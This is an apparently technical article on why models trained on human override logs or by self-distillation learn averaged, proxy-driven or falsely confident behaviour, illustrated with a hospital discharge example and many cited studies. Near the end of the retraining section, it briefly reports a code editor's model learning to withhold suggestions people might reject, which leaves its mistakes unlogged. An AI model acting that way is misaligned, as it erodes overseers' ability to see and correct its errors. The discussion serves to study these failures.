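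The main example from Weihs and colleagues is a game with several doors. The first door always gives a reward of 1, but opening it takes a secret code, which stays the same from game to game. The other doors need no code. One of them, chosen anew each game, gives 2, and the rest give −2. The expert knows which door gives 2 and opens it. A student who copies the expert can't see which door that is, and so learns to pick at random among the doors without a code. With four doors in all, this gives an average of (2 − 2 − 2)/3, or about −0.67, whereas a player who had learned the code could get 1 every time. In their four-door experiment, imitation scored −0.59.

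A student that copies first and learns from rewards afterwards still fails, because it would have to unlearn the habit of opening unlocked doors and then find the code by chance. In the experiment, the code was one of 59,049 possibilities. Learning from rewards alone scored 0 for much the same reason. The researchers' method, which copies the expert only where the student can predict the expert's action and otherwise learns from rewards, scored 1.

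Averaging can also turn two sensible plans into aimless wandering that the expert never shows. Suppose an agent stands in the middle of a corridor with a goal at one end, and can see only a short way. The expert knows which end has the goal and always walks towards it, going left in half the runs and right in the other half. The copy learns the average, so it moves left or right at random at every step. If the ends are ten steps away and the agent can see one step ahead, this random walk takes 81 steps on average to come within sight of an end. An agent that picked a direction and stuck to it would need 9.

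Weihs and colleagues used a two-dimensional version of the corridor to vary how far the expert could see while holding the student's view fixed. Students did almost as well as possible when the expert's view matched their own, and much worse when the expert could see even slightly further. The widest differences in view did not always produce the worst students, but the results still give good reason to doubt that models learn best from the best-informed overriders.

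### Ignorance and copying

Some of the loss comes from missing information, and no rule based on x could avoid it. In the discharge case, this part is 0.80 per patient, the loss from keeping everyone. Copying adds another 0.96 if the model samples its actions, or 1.20 if it picks the most common one.

In other cases, the whole loss can come from the missing information, with copying adding nothing to it. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) describes a model that learns to drive from drone footage of motorways. The footage records each car's position and speed but not its tail lights, which the human driver behind also reacts to. In a simplified version where every variable is 0 or 1, the human driver always earns the full reward of 1, while a perfect copy of the driver's recorded behaviour earns 0.5. No other rule based on the recorded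 variables could do better in this version.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that copying preserves the expert's performance if the hidden fact affects the outcome only through the expert's action. If the nurse had kept one patient in five only because the hospital's transport had stopped, the log would look the same and the loss floor would again be 0.72 bits, but a model that kept a random fifth of these patients would do their health no more harm on average than the nurse did. The loss floor measures how unpredictable the overrider is from the inputs, not how much harm the copying will do. That harm depends on whether the missing reason is a hidden confounder and on how harmful each mistake is.

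### Informed experts never demonstrate asking

In the discharge case, asking whether anybody is at home is a much better option than keeping everyone. If asking costs less than 0.80 per patient, it beats every rule in the table except the nurse's own. But the log records only "keep" and "discharge", not how the nurse found out that the home was empty, so a model that imitates the logged actions learns to give asking a probability of zero.

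Dai, Chen and colleagues (2026) proved a general version of this in *Look Before You LEAP*. In their toy case, the right answer is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a correct answer earns 1. The student can look at the answer first, for a penalty of less than 1/2. A student who never looks earns at most 1/2 on average, while one who always looks earns 1 minus the penalty. Copying the teacher can't lead to the better strategy, because the teacher already knows the answer and never looks. Giving some of the teacher's examples more weight than others doesn't help either, since none of them includes looking.

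Game-like experiments show the same thing. The appendix to *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* describes mazes that are dark until the agent presses a light switch. The expert has a map and walks the shortest path whether or not the light is on, so it shows the student the correct moves but never shows that the switch is useful. In a maze with walls, imitation scored 0.96 out of 1 when the lights were on from the start and 0.11 when the student had to switch them on. In a maze with lava, the scores were 0.88 and 0. Learning from rewards alone also scored almost nothing in the dark mazes, so they are hard even without imitation. The adaptive method that solved the door game scored 0.45 with walls and 0.80 with lava, so they are at least partly solvable.

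Copying can also weaken a model's existing habit of checking. Dai and colleagues studied models that answer questions about small details in large images. The teacher is a copy of the model that receives an enlarged crop of the relevant detail, and the student learns to match the teacher's answers from the full image. The detail takes up about 1% of the student's visual input and 68% of the teacher's. Before this training, the model used its zoom tool on every question. Models trained with four published methods used it on between 7% and 59% of questions.

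The models also lost accuracy when left to decide for themselves whether to zoom, so they apparently still needed to zoom despite that drop. They could still find the right part of the image when the researchers forced them to zoom. An assistant that learns from overrides might similarly lose the habit of asking questions, though the researchers didn't test that. Cursor had the opposite problem with Composer, where a reward based on users' reactions encouraged too many questions.

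### Why more of the same data does not help

With 100 records of identical-looking patients, a hospital can estimate the nurse's 20% override rate with a standard error of 4 percentage points. With 10,000 records, the standard error falls to 0.4 points. The model's loss then settles at 0.72 bits instead of staying slightly above that, but it falls no further because the extra records don't show who is at home either.

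Asking the expert more questions of the same kind also has limits. In DAgger, a standard technique, the student acts, and the expert then says what to do in the situations the student reached. This helps when the student drifts into situations the original records didn't cover. Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *RAIL*, tried it on simulated navigation tasks in which the expert always succeeds but knows something the student doesn't.

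| Task | Copying the expert's records | Asking the expert for more labels (DAgger) | Student learns by trial and error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the target corner | 24% | 38% | 100% |
| Cross a grid with a narrow view | 12% | 15% | 100% |
| Collect objects in a 3D room | 28% | 84% | 78% |

In the corner task, only the expert knows which of four corners is the target, and a success rate of 24% is about what a student would get by guessing one corner. The student could still succeed every time by visiting the corners in turn, which takes at most 28 of the 60 steps allowed. The expert never demonstrates this search because it has no reason to visit a second corner. The narrow-view task has a similar flaw because the expert sees in all directions and never needs to turn round, as the student must to see the obstacles.

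The extra labels made a large difference in the 3D room, so drift caused part of the trouble there. To check that missing information explained the failures, Mammadov and colleagues repeated the training with students who received the same information as the expert. All the methods then matched the expert or came close. This is a clean test of the cause, but the researchers designed these tasks to have an imitation gap, so the size of the failures is weak evidence of how large the gap would be in a hospital.

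A developer can roughly estimate the limit before training. *Active Feature Acquisition by Distilling an Oracle Teacher* (2026) trains models to choose which measurement to take next by copying a teacher that already knows the right answer. A student that always picks the teacher's most probable action can agree with the teacher only up to a ceiling that depends on how ambiguous the student's inputs are, regardless of the network or training method. The paper estimates this ceiling by checking how often the teacher's actions agree across cases with similar inputs. In the discharge case, the ceiling is 80%.

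A low ceiling is harder to interpret when the overriders are human. The decisions of two nurses with different habits and no private information could vary as much across similar patients as those of one nurse who knows which patients live alone. If outcomes are also missing, Zhang and colleagues show that even infinitely many records can't determine how well a candidate policy would perform. A nurse at one hospital who keeps patients with nobody at home and a nurse at another who keeps patients when the transport has stopped leave the same log, but the best rule for a model without that information differs between the two hospitals.

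Letting a model reason at greater length about the same inputs doesn't help either. Dai and colleagues point out that text a model generates from x alone adds no information about a fact that x doesn't contain. Adding a field to the record for who is at home would help, because x would then include that information.

### Language models and the perfect teacher

Self-distillation has made the averaging result important for language models. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (Hossain, Kousar and Tourni, 2026) restates the result for a model learning mathematics. The student attempts a problem. The teacher is the same model with a worked solution in its prompt, and at each word of the attempt, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for the next word. Let z be the problem plus the attempt so far, and R the worked solution. The best student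 then matches the teacher's probabilities averaged over all the worked solutions compatible with z, and the remaining loss is I(A; R | Z), the same quantity as in the discharge case with different letters.

Hossain and colleagues measured how much the teacher relies on the extra information by cutting off the student's attempts partway and having the model finish them. On attempts that had originally failed, a small model reached the right answer 77% of the time when it was shown the worked solution and 37% of the time without it. An unrelated solution did not help, so the advantage came from the solution's content. On attempts that had originally succeeded, the figures were 99% and 95%. The teacher's advantage is therefore largest on failed attempts, where the student is least able to reproduce what the teacher does. Around 70% of the training was on attempts that never reached a correct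 answer.

The mathematical case is more hopeful than that of override logs because the problem determines its solution, so a more capable student could work out what the teacher knows. With a model a little over twice the size, the teacher's advantage on failed attempts fell from 40 percentage points to 17. But no model, however large, can work out from a patient's temperature and oxygen readings whether anyone is at home.

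A teacher whose advice always leads to success may still teach the student nothing. Feng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *PAST*, constructed such a case. The task is to write a string of T digits, each 0 or 1, and a string is correct if all its digits are the same. The student starts out choosing each digit by a fair coin toss, so it succeeds with probability 2^(1−T), or about 0.2% for ten digits. The teacher sees the student's complete attempt, including its last digit, and recommends that last digit at every position. Anyone who followed this advice throughout would always succeed.

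The student chooses each digit using only the digits it has written so far. Those don't predict the last digit of its attempt, which is a separate coin toss, so the teacher's recommendation is 0 in half the attempts and 1 in the other half. The recommendations average out to a fair coin toss, which is how the student already chooses digits, so training changes nothing and the student still fails 99.8% of the time. The teacher's predictions differ from the student's by one bit at every position, and training can't remove any of this loss.

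The example is contrived, and the task is trivial, since a student that wrote only zeros would always be right. The failure also depends on the student training on its own attempts. If it trained on the teacher's strings, which are all 000… or 111…, it would learn to repeat the first digit and succeed every time. People who correct a system step by step are closer to the arrangement that fails, because each correction responds to what the system has just done. But Feng and colleagues found a milder version of the problem in real training on mathematics. Showing the teacher the student's complete attempts, with no other change, raised the student's average score only from 42.8% to 43.4%, which is too small a gain to mean much.

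## How do hidden reasons turn into false patterns?

A hidden reason turns into a false pattern when something in the record happens to correlate with it and the model learns to link the override to that feature instead. The patients in the earlier example had identical records, so a model could learn only an average from them. Real records differ in many ways, and some of those differences correlate with the missing fact.

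### Weekends and empty homes

In a second group of patients, the records differ only in the day of the week. Of these patients, 10% have nobody at home on weekdays and 60% have nobody at home at weekends, perhaps because weekday carers are off. The nurse again finds out which patients have nobody at home, keeps them and discharges the rest. The log records the day but not whether anyone is at home, so the best imitator gives "keep" a probability of 60% at weekends and 10% on weekdays. If it always picks the more probable action, it keeps every patient in this group at weekends and discharges every one on weekdays.

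The day of the week is a proxy, a recorded feature that correlates with the private information, so the model learns to predict overrides from it instead. The proxy is useful while the correlation lasts. If two-sevenths of the patients come up for discharge on a weekend, the rule agrees with the nurse in 81% of cases. A model without the day of the week would discharge everyone and agree in 76%.

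Then the hospital starts a weekend home-care service, and the share of weekend patients with nobody at home drops to 10%. The nurse now sends the other 90% home. The model still suggests keeping every weekend patient, so it is wrong for 90% of them, and its overall agreement with the nurse falls to 67%.

Developers usually check a model on cases held out from training, but that check would not have caught this problem. The held-out cases come from the same hospital and the same months, so 60% of the weekend patients among them also had nobody at home, and the rule does as well on them as on the training data. Removing the day would lower the score from 81% to 76%, so the check would count against removing it. Only records from after the change, or from a hospital with a different pattern of weekend patients, could expose the problem, and a developer would need some reason to look for them.

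The error rate overstates the harm in this case. If a wrong discharge counts as 10 units of harm and a needless night as 1, as before, keeping everyone is still slightly less harmful than discharging everyone when 10% have nobody at home (0.90 against 1.00 per patient). The opposite change would be much worse. If the weekday carers stopped coming and the share of weekday patients with nobody at home rose from 10% to 60%, the model would go on discharging all of them, and the average harm per patient would rise from 1 to 6.

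Hidden factors can also distort what a model learns about the effects of an action. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) gives the example of airline tickets. Prices and sales both rise sharply in the holiday season, so a model trained on the sales data may learn that higher prices sell more tickets.

A missing fact does no harm when the expert would ignore it anyway. *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* (Jamshidi, Akbari and Kiyavash, 2023) describes a driver who follows a speed limit missing from the recordings. On an open road, a model trained to copy the driver goes at an average of the speeds in its training data. In heavy traffic the driver's speed no longer depends on the limit, so copying works. The nurse would likewise keep a patient with a high fever regardless of who was at home. A developer who knew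 which cases were like this could copy those overrides more safely. But the paper also proves that deciding whether such knowledge makes imitation possible is NP-hard in general, which means that no known method does it quickly for every large problem.

### Noise that the expert did not intend

In the weekend example, the nurse knew the hidden fact. Other hidden factors change the recorded action without the expert's knowledge. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, put both kinds into one formula for the recorded action at time t:

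a_t = π_E(s_t, u_t^o) + u_t^ε.

Here s_t is the recorded state, π_E is the expert's rule, u_t^o is the expert's private information, and u_t^ε is noise that neither the expert nor the imitator sees. In the paper's example, an airline's experts use their knowledge of seasonal patterns and coming events to set a profit margin. Operating costs that the experts don't know about then change the final price. The data include the final prices but not the events or the costs.

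Random errors average out over many records, but not if the same disturbance also affects the inputs. *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) describes a drone pilot trying to fly straight in a persistent wind. The wind pushes the drone left and is still blowing a moment later, so the recorded heading veers left again. The recordings therefore contain many moments when the drone is left of the line and turning further left, and a model trained on them may learn to do the same.

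In a simplified version, the pilot steers back each second by exactly the drone's distance from the line, and the wind adds a push w_t. The drone's next position is then w_t, and its next recorded movement is −w_t + w_{t+1}. If successive gusts are unrelated, the average movement from any position is straight back to the line, and imitation recovers the pilot's rule. If their correlation is ρ, the best linear copy corrects only a fraction 1 − ρ of the distance, or a tenth when ρ = 0.9. In that same wind, if the correlation fades steadily over time, the copy would typically stray about seven times as far from the line as the pilot. More recordings would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

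Hospitals could have a similar problem. A nurse may approve a discharge without knowing that the pharmacy is several days behind, and the patient stays because the medicines aren't ready. The backlog lengthens the patient's stay so far, which is one of the model's inputs, and also causes the next recorded "keep". A model could learn from this that patients who have already stayed a long time need to stay longer. Swamy and colleagues also list shared control, where a system's assistance alters the action the person intended. Something similar happens in many override logs. For instance, an edited draft still contains the model's words wherever the user left them alone.

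Shao and colleagues separate experts' private information from noise because past actions help a model imitate the experts when they reflect the first, but mislead it when they reflect the second. Earlier ticket prices can indicate which events the experts had in mind, which a good imitator would use. They also indicate whether costs are running high, which the experts never took into account. Plain imitation uses both signals because both help predict the next recorded price. In their simulation of ticket pricing with 20,000 recorded steps, plain imitation earned little more than a random policy, with or without the history.

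Their remedy uses history from more than k steps ago, which is unrelated to the current noise if noise fades after k steps. The method learns to predict the recent past from this older history, then fits the expert's actions to those predictions instead of to the contaminated records. It came closer to the expert than the alternatives did in all their simulations. But when the noise in the ticket simulation lasted 20 steps, it did barely better than a method that ignores the experts' private information.

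The remedy also needs a value for k, which developers generally can't verify from the data, and it assumes that the noise is added to the action. That assumption doesn't fit a choice between "keep" and "discharge" well, and Shao and colleagues warn that it often fails in health care. For a discharge system, the framework is more useful for diagnosing the problem than for fixing it.

### A model's own choices as evidence

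Models that make a series of decisions can go wrong even without noise, because their inputs include their own earlier actions. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on recordings of this expert, without being told the prize's location, learns that the expert opens each box half the time and that the opened box always contains the prize. When the model picks a box itself, it predicts a prize with certainty, although the real chance is 50%.

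The expert's choice is evidence about where the prize is, but the model's own choice is not. Let θ be the hidden fact, a the action and o what follows. The correct way to update the probability of θ depends on who acted:

- after the expert acts, P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a);
- after the model acts, P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) P(o | θ, a).

The notation do(a) marks an action chosen without knowledge of θ. A model trained by plain imitation uses the upper formula even for its own actions, where the factor P(a | θ) does not belong.

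Ortega and colleagues also tried a game with five slot machines, in which the best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert picks the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Say the model starts with a probability of 20% for each machine being the best, picks the third one at random and wins nothing. The probability that the third machine is the best should fall to

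0.25 / (0.25 + 4 × 0.75) ≈ 8%.

With the extra factor, it rises instead:

(0.6 × 0.25) / (0.6 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.1 × 0.75) ≈ 33%.

Picking a machine counts 6 to 1 in its favour and a loss counts only 3 to 1 against it, so a pick that loses still counts a net 2 to 1 in the machine's favour and makes the model more confident in its choice. Ortega and colleagues show three 20-round runs each for the imitator and the corrected version. The imitator settled on a wrong machine in two runs, and the corrected version found the best machine in all three. Six runs are too few to prove much, but the arithmetic explains why the imitator gets stuck.

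*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar game with five options and 2,000 rounds. With some settings, the imitator picked an option at random and repeated it indefinitely, so it was right in only one game out of five. Small changes to the settings could decide whether it got stuck. It coped with noisier feedback when the expert made more mistakes, so a very consistent expert can be more dangerous to copy than a careless one. The slot machine example shows why. If the expert picked the best machine only 25% of the time and each of the others 18.75%, picking a machine would count only 1.33 to 1 in its favour, and a loss would outweigh that.

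A discharge system that makes a suggestion every morning could get stuck in the same way. On Monday it happens to suggest another night for a patient, and the ward agrees. On Tuesday the record shows a patient with normal readings who stayed anyway. In the nurse's log, such patients had nobody at home, so the system suggests yet another night, although nobody has asked whether this patient has someone at home.

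The remedy in both papers is DAgger-style training, in which the expert corrects the model as it acts. Ortega and colleagues point out that recordings alone are not enough, however many there are. Swamy and colleagues proved that training on the model's own attempts can eventually match the expert's average performance, but only if the model can recover from its early mistakes and its observations eventually reveal the hidden fact, whatever it does. The corner-search task described earlier probably fails the second condition, which may be why DAgger helped so little there. Hospitals often fail the first because a fall at home can't be undone.

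### Brake lights and causal confusion

Researchers on self-driving cars had seen this kind of repetition long before. Cars trained by imitation tended to keep steering or braking just because they had been doing so a moment earlier. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) attributes this to the model treating an effect of the expert's action as its cause. It gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. The light predicts braking very well in the recordings, so a model that can see the dashboard learns to brake when the light is on. If the dashboard is covered, the model has to learn to brake for pedestrians instead.

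*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* tested the idea by adding the previous action to the models' inputs in video games and other standard tasks. In the game Pong, the extra input improved predictions on held-out recordings but lowered the score in play. The paper also cites an earlier driving experiment in the video game GTA V. As with the weekend rule, the model that did better on held-out data did worse in use. A model that received the car's recent path predicted held-out driving better than one that didn't, but when it drove, it went only 54% as far, needed more than twice as many interventions and had nearly twice as many collisions, although the collision counts were very noisy.

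Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, objected that nothing in these experiments was hidden. The model could see both the pedestrian and the light, so with enough varied data it would learn to use the right one. They attributed the failures to feedback. Once the model brakes by mistake, its own braking becomes an input to its next decision, and the car drifts into situations the expert never demonstrated. If the model errs with probability ε at each of T steps, the total error can grow in proportion to T²ε, whereas an expert who corrects the model along the way can keep it in proportion to Tε.

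The objection seems right for those experiments, and it limits what they can show about override logs. Spencer and colleagues agree that a truly hidden confounder would cause failures even with unlimited data. Later work, including papers by Swamy and colleagues and by Shao and colleagues, deals with variables that really are hidden, so it is a better guide to override logs.

### Which overrides reach the log

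An override appears in a log only if the system made a suggestion and somebody checked it closely enough to object. Acceptance can mean that the nurse agreed, or was too busy to check and clicked through. Uneven checking can therefore create a false pattern. Suppose 20% of patients have nobody at home, whether they look frail or robust. The nurse checks 90% of the suggestions to discharge frail patients, but only 30% of those for robust-looking ones. The log then shows overrides for 18% of the frail patients and 6% of the robust-looking ones. A model trained on this log will learn that frail patients need another night three times as often, although the need is the same. A developer who compared the 6% with the 9% threshold worked out earlier would discharge all the robust-looking patients, although the true figure of 20% is more than twice the threshold.

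Hospital records are good evidence of how strongly attention shapes data. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic care. Patients in one severely ill class had about five times as many days with laboratory results as the healthiest patients. Researchers who keep only patients with plenty of data therefore end up with a sicker group than the hospital's patients as a whole.

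The timing of a test is informative too. *Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) examined how health system processes affect such records, across 272 common types of laboratory test. Hospitals usually take blood samples early in the morning so that the results are ready for the daily round. A sample taken in the middle of the night often means that somebody is worried about the patient. A later review, *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, reports that the hour when a clinician orders a test predicts death, in some cases better than the result does. It also describes a daily rhythm in the blood sugar of critically ill patients. Researchers first attributed this rhythm to the body clock, but later work found that it arose at least partly because staff took more samples from sicker patients.

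*Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) is the largest test of the idea, covering 42.9 million stays in 973 American hospitals. It trained models on patients' demographic details, information about the hospital and the first day's charges, which show the tests and drugs staff ordered but not the test results. The table compares these models with published ones that used the full medical record. Each score is the chance that a model ranks a patient who had the outcome above one who didn't, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

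| Outcome | Charges from the first day | Full medical record |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Stay of a week or more | 0.82 | 0.86 |

Much of the predictive power therefore seems to be available without any test results. The comparison isn't exact, because the full-record models came from two hospitals, and age and other background details accounted for a good part of the charges models' performance. Still, it supports Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues' warning that a model can look insightful by picking up what clinicians already suspect. In their example, a doctor suspects a dangerous condition and orders a test. The result is normal and the doctor stops worrying, but the model may still rate the patient as high-risk because the test was ordered.

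An override model could pick up a nurse's suspicion in the same way. If the nurse tends to order an extra blood test for patients who seem muddled, and later keeps them in hospital, the order becomes a proxy for the nurse's impression. The model's suggestions will look good as long as the nurse continues to form that impression and order the test. If staff start relying on the model and order fewer of these tests, the model loses the proxy and has nothing to replace it.

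### Retraining on the results

Retraining can preserve a false pattern, because the model's suggestions affect the actions recorded in the next log. In the weekend example, only 10% of patients have nobody at home once the home-care service has started, but the model suggests keeping every patient. If the nurse overrides half of the wrong suggestions and accepts the rest, 45% of the weekend patients go home and 55% stay. A model retrained on these final actions will learn that "keep" is still the more common action at weekends, and will continue to suggest it. The nurse would have to override more than 56% of the wrong suggestions for retraining to reverse the pattern.

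The same habit would have made the model more confident before the service started, when 60% of weekend patients needed to stay. If the nurse had missed half of the needless stays among the other 40%, the next log would have shown "keep" for 80% of weekend patients, although nothing about the patients had changed. Ortega and colleagues describe an extreme version for language models, in which a model's own text is added to its training data and retraining only confirms its biases.

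Retraining can also remove the chance to override. Cursor's code editor, for instance, learned to withhold suggestions that programmers would probably have rejected. When the model suggests nothing, the log records no acceptance or rejection. If the model has wrongly stopped making a kind of suggestion, including sound advice that people found difficult, later logs will contain little evidence of the mistake.

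## Can training on better-informed answers make a model falsely confident?

Training on better-informed answers can make a model falsely confident, and it did serious damage in some experiments with mathematics problems. In other experiments, nearly the same training made the model less certain. The results disagree partly because "confidence" refers to several different quantities.

### Three meanings of confidence

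A model trained on an override log can estimate the chance that a human would override a suggestion. That is different from the chance that the suggestion is wrong, and a model can be well calibrated about overrides while being badly wrong about errors.

Suppose a hospital has two wards of equal size, and its system suggests discharge for every patient in a certain group. On the quiet ward, 10% of these suggestions are wrong, but a cautious nurse keeps 30% of these patients. On the busy ward, 30% are wrong, but the staff have little time to check and keep 10%.

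| Ward | Suggestions that are wrong | Suggestions the staff override | Model's predicted chance of an override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 10% | 30% | 30% |
| Busy | 30% | 10% | 10% |

The model predicts overrides perfectly. But if its predictions are read as the chance that a suggestion is wrong, they are 20 points too high on the quiet ward and 20 points too low on the busy one. A hospital-wide check would miss the problem, because the override rate and the error rate both average 20%. If the hospital sent the suggestions with the highest predicted chance of an override for a second opinion, it would send the quiet ward's, even though a larger share of the busy ward's suggestions are wrong.

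Language models that write out their reasoning also express uncertainty in words such as "wait" and "maybe", and these words need not match either probability. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) examined cases where a model questioned its working without having hit a visible error. Across four models, the working had gone wrong in only about 24% of these cases. Doubt was still useful when the researchers added it to failed attempts by two models that rarely express it. They cut off each attempt, inserted a remark such as "Wait, is that correct?" and let the model continue. About 15% of the attempts then reached the right answer, although the remark gave no hint of what the mistake was.

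### How self-distillation works

Most of the evidence on false confidence comes from self-distillation. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) describes the usual procedure for a mathematics problem that comes with a worked solution.

1. The student, which is the model with only the problem in its prompt, writes an attempt.
2. The teacher is the same model with the worked solution added to its prompt. It writes nothing. At each position in the student's attempt, it gives a probability to every token that could come next, out of a vocabulary of about 150,000.
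3. The training procedure compares these probabilities with the student's own at the same positions.
4. It adjusts the model to bring the student closer to the teacher. If the student gives a token a probability of 10% and the teacher gives it 60%, the token becomes more likely. If the teacher gives it 1%, the token becomes less likely.
5. The procedure repeats these steps with new problems. The teacher often stays fixed at the original model, though some versions update it slowly.

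After training, the model has to solve problems without seeing the solution. The method is appealing because it gives feedback on every token, whereas a reward for a correct final answer gives one number for an attempt that may run to thousands of tokens. In the original version, the student wrote one attempt of at most 1,024 tokens per problem. The reward-based method it was compared with needed eight attempts of up to 16,000 tokens each, although Robert and Qader point out that a self-distillation step takes about twice as long to compute.

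In a simpler version, the model writes complete answers while it can see the solution, and is then fine-tuned on those answers as if it had written them unaided. This is closer to copying an override log, where the final answer also depends on something missing from the inputs.

### Fewer doubts and worse answers

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, measured how extra information changes a model's written reasoning. They took 100 mathematics problems that a 7-billion-parameter model solved in one-eighth to one-half of its attempts, and had the model answer them with different amounts of help. They counted ten hedging words in the responses, including "wait", "hmm", "perhaps" and "maybe". The last column of the table gives the average count divided by the average response length.

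| Extra information in the prompt | Correct | Tokens per answer | Hedging words per answer | Hedging words per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| Final write-up of the solution, without the working | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| An answer the model wrote earlier with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| Full solution, including the working | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

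The number of hedging words fell by 95%, but much of that drop is because the answers were much shorter. Relative to length, hedging still fell by about two-thirds.

This is reasonable when the solution is in the prompt, because the model has little to be unsure about. It becomes a problem when the model trains on such answers and then has to work without the solution. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of the model on 800 correct answers it had written unaided, and another on 800 correct answers it had written with the full solution in view. They tested both copies on two years of the AIME, a hard American school competition, and on two easier sets of problems.

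| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 54.79 | 37.92 | 89.06 | 92.19 |
| 800 unaided answers | 51.04 | 40.00 | 87.66 | 90.93 |
| 800 answers with the solution in view | 20.21 | 12.71 | 57.03 | 65.52 |

All 1,600 answers were correct, so wrong answers can't explain the collapse. The AIME has only 30 questions a year, so each question is worth more than three points, but a 35-point fall that recurs on the other tests is far too large to be chance.

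The experiment doesn't isolate hedging, however. The informed answers averaged about 2,000 tokens and the unaided ones about 12,000, so the model may have learned mainly to stop working too soon.

Kim and colleagues therefore trained the model with rewards for correct final answers and a penalty wherever one of the ten hedging words appeared, even in a correct answer. The answers became shorter and the scores fell, though by less than under self-distillation. They suggest that their list may have missed some ways of expressing doubt. This experiment is the best evidence that discouraging hedging is itself harmful. But the list includes "check" and "actually", which often introduce real checking, so the harm may come more from losing the checks than from losing the doubt.

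Step-by-step self-distillation with the full solution in the teacher's prompt also lowered the same model's AIME 2024 score, by about 40%, while training on rewards raised it slightly, from 54.7 to 56.0. Updating the teacher along with the student made the results worse, because the teacher became more confident as the student did. When the researchers asked the informed model to express as much uncertainty as possible, it used 31.4 hedging words per answer instead of 8.8, but training with that prompt still lowered the scores substantially.

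In one of its wrong answers, the self-distilled model made a mistake it might have caught if it had expressed doubt. The problem asks how many ways a grid of two rows and three columns can be filled with digits so that the two numbers read across add up to 999 and the three numbers read downwards add up to 99. The model worked out that the top row's digits add up to 8 and that each column's digits add up to 9. It then counted ten options for each column, left out the condition on the top row and answered 1,000. The model trained on rewards kept rechecking the conditions and got the right answer, 45.

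### Why knowing the solution discourages doubt

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-Self-Distillation for Reasoning RL via Pointwise Mutual Information*, trace the effect to the feedback on individual tokens. Let x be the problem, c the solution, y the next token in the student's attempt and h the attempt so far. In a common form of self-distillation, the feedback on y is

u = log [ π(y | x, c, h) / π(y | x, h) ],

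which is positive if seeing the solution makes the token more likely and negative if it makes the token less likely. Suppose the student gives "Wait" a probability of 10% at some point and the teacher gives it 1%. Then u = log 0.1 ≈ −2.3, and training discourages the word. If the solution raises the probability of "holds" from 20% to 60%, u = log 3 ≈ 1.1, and training encourages it.

In real attempts, Shen and colleagues found strongly positive values for words such as "Given" and "holds", and strongly negative ones for "Wait", "Maybe" and "Alternatively". Kim and colleagues similarly found that the student and teacher disagreed between 1.9 and 6.8 times as much at hedging words as they did on average. The teacher's prompt already contains the answer, so searching for it looks unnecessary, even though the student still has to search.

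If the feedback has the wrong sign, reversing it should help, and it did. On an 8-billion-parameter model, training on rewards alone gave an average score of 57.4 across five mathematics tests. Adding self-distillation lowered the score to 30.6, while adding the reversed feedback instead raised it to 65.7. The three methods ranked in the same order on the other four models, though some of the differences were smaller. These results fit the explanation well, but the reversed feedback also kept the model's attempts varied, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from hedging.

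### The argument that uncertainty should rise

In September 2026, Hossain and colleagues argued for the opposite effect. Under their training objective, as explained earlier, the best student matches an average of the teacher's predictions. If the teacher is sure of one thing for some solutions and of another thing for others, the average is unsure. In symbols,

H(average of the teacher's predictions) ≥ average of H(teacher's predictions),

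where H is again entropy.

The discharge case is an extreme example. The nurse is certain about every patient and so has zero entropy, while the best imitator has 0.72 bits. A model that started with a 1% probability of "keep" would have only 0.08 bits, so learning to copy the nurse would correctly make it much less certain.

Hossain and colleagues saw signs of this in training. Their smallest student's entropy reached 0.70 under standard self-distillation, compared with 0.49 when they trained it mostly on attempts that ended in the right answer.

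They also caution that the theorem doesn't describe exactly what they trained, because their training procedure caps how much any single token can contribute, and the cap removed more than 90% of the signal that pushes probabilities up. They add that a student capable enough to work out the solution for itself would have nothing to average over.

### How far the results can be reconciled

Part of the disagreement comes from how training measures the gap between teacher and student. Let q be the teacher's probabilities and p the student's. Hossain and colleagues used the forward divergence, KL(q ‖ p), which penalises the student for giving a low probability to anything the teacher considers likely. Many other methods use the reverse divergence, KL(p ‖ q), which penalises the student for giving a high probability to anything the teacher considers unlikely.

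With the forward divergence, the best student takes the ordinary average of the teacher's predictions. With the reverse divergence, it raises each prediction to the power of its share of cases, multiplies them, and rescales the results so they add up to 1. *DemoPSD* (2026) makes the same contrast between adding and multiplying probabilities. Multiplication gives an option a substantial probability only if all the predictions support it, which makes the result sharper.

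The difference matters in the discharge case, where one patient in five has nobody at home. This time the nurse gives the right action a probability of 99% instead of 100%.

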